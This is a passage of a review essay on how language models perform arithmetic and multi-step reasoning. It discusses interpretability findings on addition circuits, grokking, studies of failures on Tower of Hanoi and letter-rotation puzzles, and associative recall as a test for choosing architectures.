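Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models add, subtract, multiply and divide with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a single algorithm. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, or passes on information that later neurons use, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

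Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do the calculations. They could match 91% of these neurons to a rule people can describe. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. They chose the list of possible rules themselves, so the neurons may differ less from one another, or fit their rules less closely, than the labels suggest.

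Much of the disagreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 follows a small part of a slow wave. Many such neurons together could add angles quite accurately, just as many short straight lines can approximate a circle.

Nikankin and colleagues have the better evidence on the substantive question, which is whether the rules fit together well enough to cover every case. They found that some neurons did not respond to problems their rule should have covered. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so it did not lack relevant rules, but those neurons gave the right answer less support. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock might be one of several methods that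 a model uses together.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, fits both accounts to some extent. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread paper series that when Haiku adds two numbers, one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

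A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the exact path as a lookup table. One of its entries responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5. Zhou and colleagues found the same division between rough size and exact digits in GPT-2 XL. But a lookup table for last digits and a circle with period 10 would produce identical answers, so the table doesn't rule out that the model computes with angles. Anthropic's method also doesn't trace how attention patterns form, and attention did a large part of the exact computation in GPT-2 XL.

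### Months are on a circle, but the sum is not

Sums such as 36 + 59 are an imperfect test of whether the small network's algorithm transfers, because the network learned modular addition rather than ordinary addition. Calendar questions such as "What month is six months after August?" are a fairer test, because they require addition modulo 12. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that a model might answer by moving around that circle.

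*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B does not add the way small networks do on modular arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours of the day. For shifts of up to one full cycle, it got 82% of the questions about months right, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% about hours.

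Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. They located the addition in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. When they copied the state from the question about August into an unrelated sum such as 3 + 5, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never gave a month. The copied states for sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums lead to March. If the model had been adding on a 12-month circle, those two sums would have looked the same at this point.

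Copying also worked in the other direction. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into questions about other months led the model to answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Results for weekdays and hours were weaker but clear.

The same experiment shows where some of the errors come from. The model often gets the answer wrong when asked for the month twenty months after October. But in 63% of the tests on wrongly answered questions like this, layer 18 contained the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, June in this example.

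For this computation, the model relies mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Switching them off reduced its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 5 and 10 both indicate a remainder of 2, and the group with period 2 indicates an even number, all of which fit the answer, 22.

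Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle represents the remainder of the sum. So Llama performs something very like the small network's modular addition, several times in parallel, with moduli that come from the decimal system rather than the calendar. Yet it can't reliably add modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked.

The circle of months is present in the model's vector for "August" throughout the layers, but at the final position it appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle would have attributed the wrong algorithm to the model. How the model converts 14 to February is still unknown, and Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently.

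### How much does a periodic pattern prove?

The wave patterns can also be misleading. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including word-embedding methods that predate transformers. The peaks appeared even without a model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

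To find out when the pattern is usable, Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They tested whether a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with the transformer. It did no better than chance with an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10. This is possible because the average vector for numbers ending in 3 can differ from the average for numbers ending in 4 even when the individual vectors are too scattered to tell the two groups apart.

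The scattering depends on what a network can learn from context. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, while preserving how often each number appeared overall. The transformer still developed the waves, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

Fu and colleagues criticise both Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for inferring too much from wave patterns. This seems unfair, since each group also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed. The criticism does apply to studies that look only at the patterns.

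Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, and their results help explain why language models have so much in common with the small network. The Llama 3 tokeniser splits long numbers into blocks of up to three digits, so a nine-digit number becomes three blocks. Each block of the answer is the sum of the two corresponding blocks and any carry, modulo 1,000. Long addition therefore contains modular addition, and every network trained on it developed usable circles. When each number fitted into a single block, no sum had to wrap around, and the results varied with the training method and the random starting point.

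The periods also depended on the number base. Networks that learned six-digit addition in base 15 developed usable features for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but no usable features appeared in base 16. Fu and colleagues argue that a network can split the problem into smaller ones in bases 10 and 15, which are products of two different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of 2.

Findings about how small networks represent numbers have transferred well to language models. Classifiers could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number vectors of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. There is only a partial match in how the models add. Llama 3.1 8B adds angles in small groups of neurons, as the small networks' algorithm would suggest, but it combines many such groups with an estimate of the sum's size. Nobody has traced the full calculation in any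 language model, and there is no public evidence about the mechanism in the frontier models of late 2026.

Large models also have to carry digits, which the small network never did. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors, cites research showing that language models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also cites a finding that errors in sums of about ten digits are often off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. The clock algorithm does not explain these errors.

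### Grokking in its original setting

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that small networks trained on small algorithmic datasets can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples well after they have overfitted the training data. This took more training on smaller datasets.

Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained a network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, or about 3,800. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the same examples.

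The network also needed weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than computing them all with one compact method, so weight decay slowly pushes the network towards the method. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network memorised the examples and never generalised.

The network learned gradually, even though its accuracy on new pairs jumped suddenly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well the network did using only those frequencies at different points in training. This score improved steadily long before accuracy on new pairs rose. They describe three phases: the network memorises the examples, then gradually builds the clock alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs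 jumps in the last phase, after the clock is in place.

Grokking is not specific to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on algorithmic data. They trace it to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training examples across a wide range of large weight sizes, but it does well on new examples only within a narrower range. If its weights start outside that range, it memorises first and generalises once they reach it. Grokking is therefore a product of the training set-up, and the fact that a task is algorithmic is not enough reason to expect it.

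### Why pretraining is different

Most of the text in pretraining is new to the model, so its training score already measures how well it generalises. The model is therefore unlikely to go through a long period of fitting the training data perfectly while failing on everything else. But some material recurs, such as famous quotations and simple sums, so a model could still memorise "7 + 8 = 15" long before it learned to add.

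The available evidence suggests that large models learn arithmetic gradually. As Fu and colleagues pretrained their transformer, the waves and the classifier's accuracy rose smoothly together. They also trained networks only on short sums, repeating the same half a million pairs about 1,000 times. With one common training method, one of these runs grokked and another never generalised. Switching from repeated sums to ordinary text was enough to remove the sudden jump.

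Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. Its final set of rules accumulated gradually, and the same kind of rules explained most of its correct answers at every stage. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, Pythia was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so they would have missed a sudden change before then.

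These results weaken the case for training much longer on the same data as high-quality text runs out. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a sign that such training could move a model from memorisation to understanding. This might work for a skill with a compact rule behind it, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, where the held-back pairs all followed the same rule as the training pairs. But most facts in ordinary text don't follow from any rule, and no amount of repetition will let a model infer one person's date of birth from another's. Even the network that learned to combine invented facts by grokking first had to memorise each fact.

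### What researchers call grokking in large models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, strictly defines grokking as test accuracy becoming nearly perfect only long after training accuracy does. Studies of large models have used the word more loosely.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports sudden gains during reinforcement learning.

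| Setting | What counts as grokking | Does the model succeed on its training examples before the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, strict definition | Test accuracy becomes nearly perfect long after training accuracy | Yes |
| OLMoE pretraining | Test scores keep improving after the training loss has levelled off | Not necessarily |
| Reinforcement learning | Success on the training problems jumps after a long period of little progress | No |

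The OLMoE result is the closest of these to the original phenomenon. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says that different capabilities enter their grokking phases at different times in large-scale pretraining, so many separate delays might average into a smooth curve. But a levelled-off loss does not mean that a model has memorised its examples perfectly. Pretraining also keeps supplying new text, so a later improvement in mathematics may come from mathematical text that has only just been added. In the small network, every later gain had to come from the same 3,800 examples. To show the same in a language model, an experimenter would have to stop adding relevant text and see whether the improvement continued.

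In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made hardly any progress for a long time on Manufactoria, a family of synthetic programming puzzles, and then improved abruptly. The same happened when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and when Nemotron, a 14-billion-parameter model, learned a different group of Manufactoria puzzles. Networks in the original grokking experiments fit their training data long before they generalized, whereas these models were still failing on their training problems before the jump. The paper presents the jumps as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures and does more than sharpen existing ones. That may be right, but an existing but unreliable skill could produce the same curve.

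As with chains of lookups, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a puzzle takes eight independent steps and only a complete solution earns a reward, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.4% of the puzzles. At 90% per step it solves 43%, and at 99% it solves 92%. Steady improvement on individual steps would therefore look like a long plateau in the share of puzzles solved, followed by a sharp rise.

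*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) develops a theory of such plateaus for training on a mixture of short and long problems. At first, the model earns rewards on long problems only through lucky guesses, which teach it almost nothing. Training on short problems keeps improving the features that the long ones need, even after the model stops making visible progress on the short ones. Once the model can solve a few long problems properly, the rewards become informative and accuracy rises quickly.

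In both the theory and the findings of Nanda and colleagues, steady progress continues while the curve is flat, but the plateaus end for different reasons. The small network had already built its method, and its performance improved when weight decay removed the memorised answers. In the theory of reinforcement learning, the model has no memorised answers to remove, and the plateau ends when practice on short problems lets the model begin to solve longer ones.

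## Do failures on controlled puzzles predict failures of large reasoning models?

Between 2023 and 2025, three groups of researchers tested language models on puzzles whose length or form could be adjusted. They argued that the models break down on long or unfamiliar problems, and that much of their apparent reasoning repeats familiar patterns. Most of the failures they measured were real, but their broader conclusions have been a poor guide to what later models can do, because the failures depended heavily on how the tested models had been trained and, in one case, partly on how the researchers set up the puzzles.

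### Multiplying by familiar pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without using any two that are next to each other. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from almost perfect on the smallest problems to almost zero on the largest.

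To test whether the models had simply lacked training on the task, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems drawn from a set of about 1.8 million, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, so it lacked length generalisation, the ability to solve problems longer than those in training. Including worked solutions in the training data did not help with larger problems. To see whether the model would eventually grok multiplication, they continued training far beyond the point where its scores levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, but it did not improve on larger problems.

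To explain the pattern, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate result to the numbers it came from. For example, the calculation of 7 × 49 starts with 7 × 9 = 63, so the last digit is 3 and the 6 is carried. Then 7 × 4 plus the carried 6 gives 34, making the answer 343. The calculation of 7 × 149 begins with the same steps, so if a model's training data includes the first problem, it also includes a large part of the second.

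"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) found that the partial calculations behind correctly answered test problems had appeared in the training data significantly more often than those behind wrongly answered ones. It concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen, without learning the general procedure. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a model that had learned the procedure imperfectly would also be more reliable on the steps it had practised most.

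The written working provides stronger evidence. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size GPT-3 had not seen in that round of training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. This would be rare if the model obtained its answers from its working. Some digits are also easy to get without the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is usually easy to guess from their first digits. The models got these digits right far more often than whole answers.

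### How far compounding errors limit a model

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that transformers might be inherently limited on long problems. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε. If the steps are independent and all matter, it gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

For a chain in which each step uses the previous result, they allow for some luck. Let c be the largest probability that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. The probability sₙ that the result is right after n steps then satisfies

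sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c,

and in the long run it cannot stay above c / (c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, this limit is about 1%. Dziri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a calculation that starts from a wrong number will seldom reach the right one by accident.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which doesn't hold for a model that checks its work. If the model finds and repairs an existing mistake 9% of the time at each step, the same formula allows a success rate of up to 90%, no matter how long the chain is. Models trained to reason at length do check their work, though not always successfully.

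The error rate also differs between models and, as with chains of lookups, a small drop in errors per step greatly improves results on long problems. The theorem shows that a fixed error rate ruins a long enough calculation if mistakes go uncorrected, but it does not give the length at which a particular model or its successors will fail.

### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

A failure to learn multiplication could come from the architecture or from the training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing small transformers that failed with one that succeeded. They trained a two-layer network from random weights on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better. But the same two-layer network reached 100%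 when trained with Deng, Choi and Shieber's method, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them.

The failing networks had trouble with the middle digits of the answer. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the last digit needs only 1 × 5. The fourth digit from the right needs four products, 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48, plus a carry of 1 from the digits to its right. The total is 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The networks quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third from the right, but never learned the other four.

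In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and the second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues then gave the failing network one extra training target, the running total at each digit, which is 49 in the example. With this target, the network reached 99% without seeing written steps, which showed that two layers were enough and that ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

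Bai and colleagues blame the standard training recipe, which doesn't lead a network to connect distant digits. They also say that scaling does not help, but their evidence is the 12-layer network, which is still tiny. They cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, which suggests that scale, or the larger training effort that usually comes with it, helps a lot.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication inherently requires connections between distant digits. Wei writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its two bits. Long multiplication then needs only local steps, in which values move diagonally into one column and carries move along that column. A network with 321 parameters, which looks only at each cell and its immediate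 neighbours, learned these steps from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

This is impressive length generalisation, but Wei built much of the algorithm into the experiment. The grid already contains all the products of single bits, and Wei trained the network on the correct next state of the grid at every step. A language model that reads digits in a row gets neither kind of help. Wei also trained five other networks on the same grid, including two kinds of transformer with position information. All of them learned to predict a single step perfectly, but got every answer wrong when they had to apply the step repeatedly to larger grids. Perfect accuracy on one step is therefore weak evidence that a network can carry out a whole procedure, even a very simple one.

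### Four-digit multiplication in 2026

In July 2026 tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy without writing any steps, while GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%. Neither model allows prefilling, which may have distorted both scores, but Qwen3.5-397B allows it and scored 99.3%.

GPT-4's failure to multiply three-digit numbers was thus a poor guide to what transformers can do, and so was the failure of small networks on four-digit ones. But we can't conclude that GPT-5.5 has learned a general procedure. There are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers. At about 20 tokens each, which is Dziri and colleagues' estimate for their own training data, a complete list would take up 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text that Geiping and colleagues used to train the looped model Huginn. A developer could easily train on much of the list, and nobody outside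 OpenAI knows what GPT-5.5 was trained on. A test on ten-digit or twenty-digit numbers would be more informative, because no training set could cover those.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The models in *Faith and Fate* had not been trained to write long chains of thought, which by 2025 was the standard way to improve reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models with this training in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles of adjustable length because they suspected that scores on mathematics competitions partly reflect questions leaked into training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people found the 2025 problems easier.

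In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks lies on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

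M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

The first few values are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and in general M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rule for choosing the next move stays just as simple.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at about 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
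| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 |

The number of moves needed grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so four of each colour take 24. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

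Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort. The Claude and DeepSeek models could each write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length. Beyond a certain length, which differed from model to model, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

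Two further results suggested that the length of the solutions did not fully explain the failure. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got longer, although they had plenty of tokens left. The collapse also came at about the same point when the prompt contained a solution algorithm that the models only had to follow. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face fundamental barriers.

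### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, was the most pointed reply and appeared within days. It argued that the experiments didn't separate failures to reason from failures to write out a long answer. A full solution for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens (see the table above). Models also sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose and said so. In another user's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

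Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Lawsen takes this as proof that the models understood the puzzle.

The River Crossing puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs of people and the boat holds three, yet models received a score of zero for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, also criticises the use of unsolvable starting positions.

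Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version of their paper that leaves out River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Accuracy still collapsed on the smaller puzzles. In River Crossing, it mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. In the Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at seven or eight disks, long before the models reached the token limit. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that the models may have stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

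This explanation fits the shrinking amount of reasoning but not the position of the mistakes. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. If the model had only stopped writing early, its list of moves would have been unfinished but correct.

Random slips are a more plausible explanation, since language models usually choose each token with some randomness and a single bad choice ruins the list. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it did slightly better, at 18.2%, and collapsed at nine disks.

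The results also don't look like a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks. If that means it solved 95% of these 31-move puzzles, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and at that rate it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. Its accuracy on those was near zero. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with ten. The model evidently became less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew. Solutions for three to five disks are common in textbooks and on the web, so it may have partly recalled them, but the experiments do not establish this.

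Solution length is also a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a trivial rule, whereas Blocks World requires a search. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. They note that a model could manage 31 moves of Hanoi but not 11 of River Crossing, and suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They therefore compare scores only within a puzzle. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for a general barrier, since the point of collapse then reflects what each model was trained on.

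The disagreement about programs is mostly about what to test. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that writes code to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, and note that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They are right that reciting a well-known program shows little about reasoning. But listing every move is also a narrow test, because it requires applying one known rule hundreds of times. Giving the models the algorithm did not help them, which also suggests that they had more trouble carrying out a procedure than finding one.

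How well a model does at work depends partly on whether it can hand repetitive steps to a program. A model that writes correct code for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi can run it instead of listing 32,767 moves by hand. Early mistakes in a long chain of written steps are a concern when no program can check them, such as when tracking the exceptions in a long contract. The threshold of seven or eight disks, however, describes models from early 2025.

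### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues made the broadest claim of the three groups. They proposed that a chain of thought works only when a problem resembles the training data, and that apparent reasoning can otherwise be "a brittle mirage". To test this, they trained their own networks, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on artificial data made of letters.

The main experiments use strings of four letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE would become PPLEA. A two-step problem names two operations, and the network writes the intermediate string before the final answer. For "rotate, then shift", it should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then into CCYRN.

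Zhao and colleagues then changed the test problems in three ways.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Train on three of the four pairs of operations, test on the fourth | Accuracy falls from 100% to 0.01% |
| The length | Train on four letters, test on three or five | Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% |
| The format | Insert, delete or replace tokens in the question | Accuracy falls as the number of changes grows |

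The network failed on new tasks even though it had practised both operations. After training on every pair except "shift, then shift", it wrote the correct intermediate string for that pair every time but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues describe such cases as correct reasoning with an inconsistent answer. But the written reasoning in a two-step problem is essentially one intermediate string, so the simplest description is that the network performed the first operation correctly and then the wrong second one, because it had never seen a shift follow a shift.

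Even the 0.01% score was luck, because the wrong operation gives the right answer for a few strings. For example, rotating and shifting ANAN both give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. A network trained only on "rotate, then shift" always answered "shift, then rotate" correctly, but always with the wrong intermediate string. These two operations give the same final result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN), and the network evidently ignored the requested order and used the one it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which the order does matter, a network trained on one order got every problem in the other order wrong.

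On strings of unfamiliar length, the networks tended to add or drop letters until their working was as long as it had been in training. This was partly because every training example had the same length. Performance on new lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text into chunks that exposed the networks to a mixture of lengths.

The format test is harder to interpret. Changes to the letters and to the names of the operations caused the most errors, and changes to the other words caused far fewer. But even a careful person would fail a question that has lost the name of an operation, because they couldn't tell what to do. So only the errors caused by changes to the other words are clear signs of brittleness.

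The networks quickly learned to solve new kinds of problem when these made up just 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. This fits the claim that the networks depend on familiar examples, but it also suggests that they already had most of what they needed to solve the new problems.

Zhao and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem that a model's average error on test problems is at most the sum of its error on the training data, a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, and a term for chance. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that an unfamiliar problem *causes* errors. When no test problem could have occurred in training, as with three-letter strings after training on four-letter ones, the distance term alone is twice the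 largest possible error, so the theorem doesn't constrain the error.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To test whether their results hold outside this artificial setting, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. Before fine-tuning, both gave random answers to these problems.

| Test after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
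| Two steps, familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| Two steps, new pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Two steps, with an operation missing from the fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of external validity, meaning that large models reason with the same brittleness as their small networks. The most informative result is the score on one-step problems. A model that can do two operations in a row can do one, so its failure cannot be due to difficulty. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce answers with exactly two steps, and it did so even when the problem needed only one.

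The experiment uses a larger model and adds ordinary pretraining but keeps the artificial task and the narrow fine-tuning, which makes it the kind of partial test that Liu recommends. It shows that neither size, up to 14 billion parameters, nor pretraining protects a model from the effects of narrow fine-tuning. How the same models reason in ordinary use remains untested. One way to test that would be to explain the two operations in plain English, without any fine-tuning, and ask for one, two and three steps. Rotation by 13 letters is a well-known way to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it was almost certainly in Qwen3-14B's training data.

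The claim about large models is also hard to test, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. There is a risk of circular reasoning, since a defender of the mirage account can explain any success on a new kind of problem by saying that something in the training data must have resembled it. The account yields a testable prediction only when someone measures the resemblance before the test, which so far has been possible only for models whose relevant training the researchers controlled.

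### Narrow training, long problems and open conjectures

The finding that narrow training produces narrow skills has transferred well to large models. GPT-3 learned multiplication only for the sizes it had practised, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B learned letter problems only for the number of steps they had practised. GPT-4o had similar trouble with invented facts, which it could repeat after fine-tuning but could not combine. A company that fine-tunes a model on one type of form or one length of report may therefore find that the model does poorly on others. Adding a few examples of each variation to the training data may be enough to fix this, as it was for the letter networks.

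A frontier model's training includes problems of many lengths, formats and combinations of steps, which is the sort of variety that the three groups found missing. Their findings therefore don't show that a frontier model's skills are narrow.

Accuracy also still falls as problems get longer, at least when models can't write out their work. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell this way on Subramani's chains of clues. But the length at which the decline begins has increased quickly, since Astra's predecessor failed most of the time on even the shortest chains. A puzzle that every current model fails is therefore useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what the next one will be unable to do.

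The strongest evidence against the broad conclusions comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the unique games conjecture, a famous open question about how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. No proof existed before then, so the models could not have seen one in training. They may well have combined familiar techniques, as human mathematicians do, but if that counts as matching familiar patterns, then the claim that models only match familiar patterns no longer predicts that they will fail on unfamiliar problems.

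Such a proof doesn't imply that the same models could list 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error. A system that searches for a proof can try many approaches, check them and discard the ones that fail, while the simulator in the puzzle experiments checked a single list of moves and stopped at the first illegal one. A model can be unreliable at long routine tasks done in one attempt and still solve problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

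## Do designs and training data chosen on synthetic tasks pay off in real language models?

Developers can also use synthetic tasks to choose between network designs before paying to train a full-sized model, and as training material. Both uses have had some success. Differences in ability at a simple lookup task explained most of the performance gap between two families of language model. But networks that gained the ability to solve parity became only slightly better at language, if at all. Training on artificial logic puzzles and invented family trees has made small language models better at natural problems, although it is not clear what they learned.

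### Looking things up in the text

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. By 2023, several designs that needed less computation seemed to predict text almost as well. Many of them were gated convolutions, which mix each token's vector with earlier vectors using weights that depend on the distance between the tokens, not on the tokens themselves.

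Associative recall is a synthetic task that exposes the weakness of this approach. The network reads a list of keys and values, then has to give the values for some of the keys:

A 4 B 3 C 6 B ? A ?

The answers are 3 and 4. The first B is four positions before the second, and the first A is eight positions before the second. Attention finds both by matching their content, but a convolution needs suitable weights for every distance at which a match might occur.

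Ordinary text requires the same skill. If an article has introduced Tim Rice and the word "Tim" appears again, a good model predicts "Rice". In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and picked out the tokens that completed a word pair seen earlier in the same text but uncommon in the training data. These tokens were 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between gated-convolution and attention models. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

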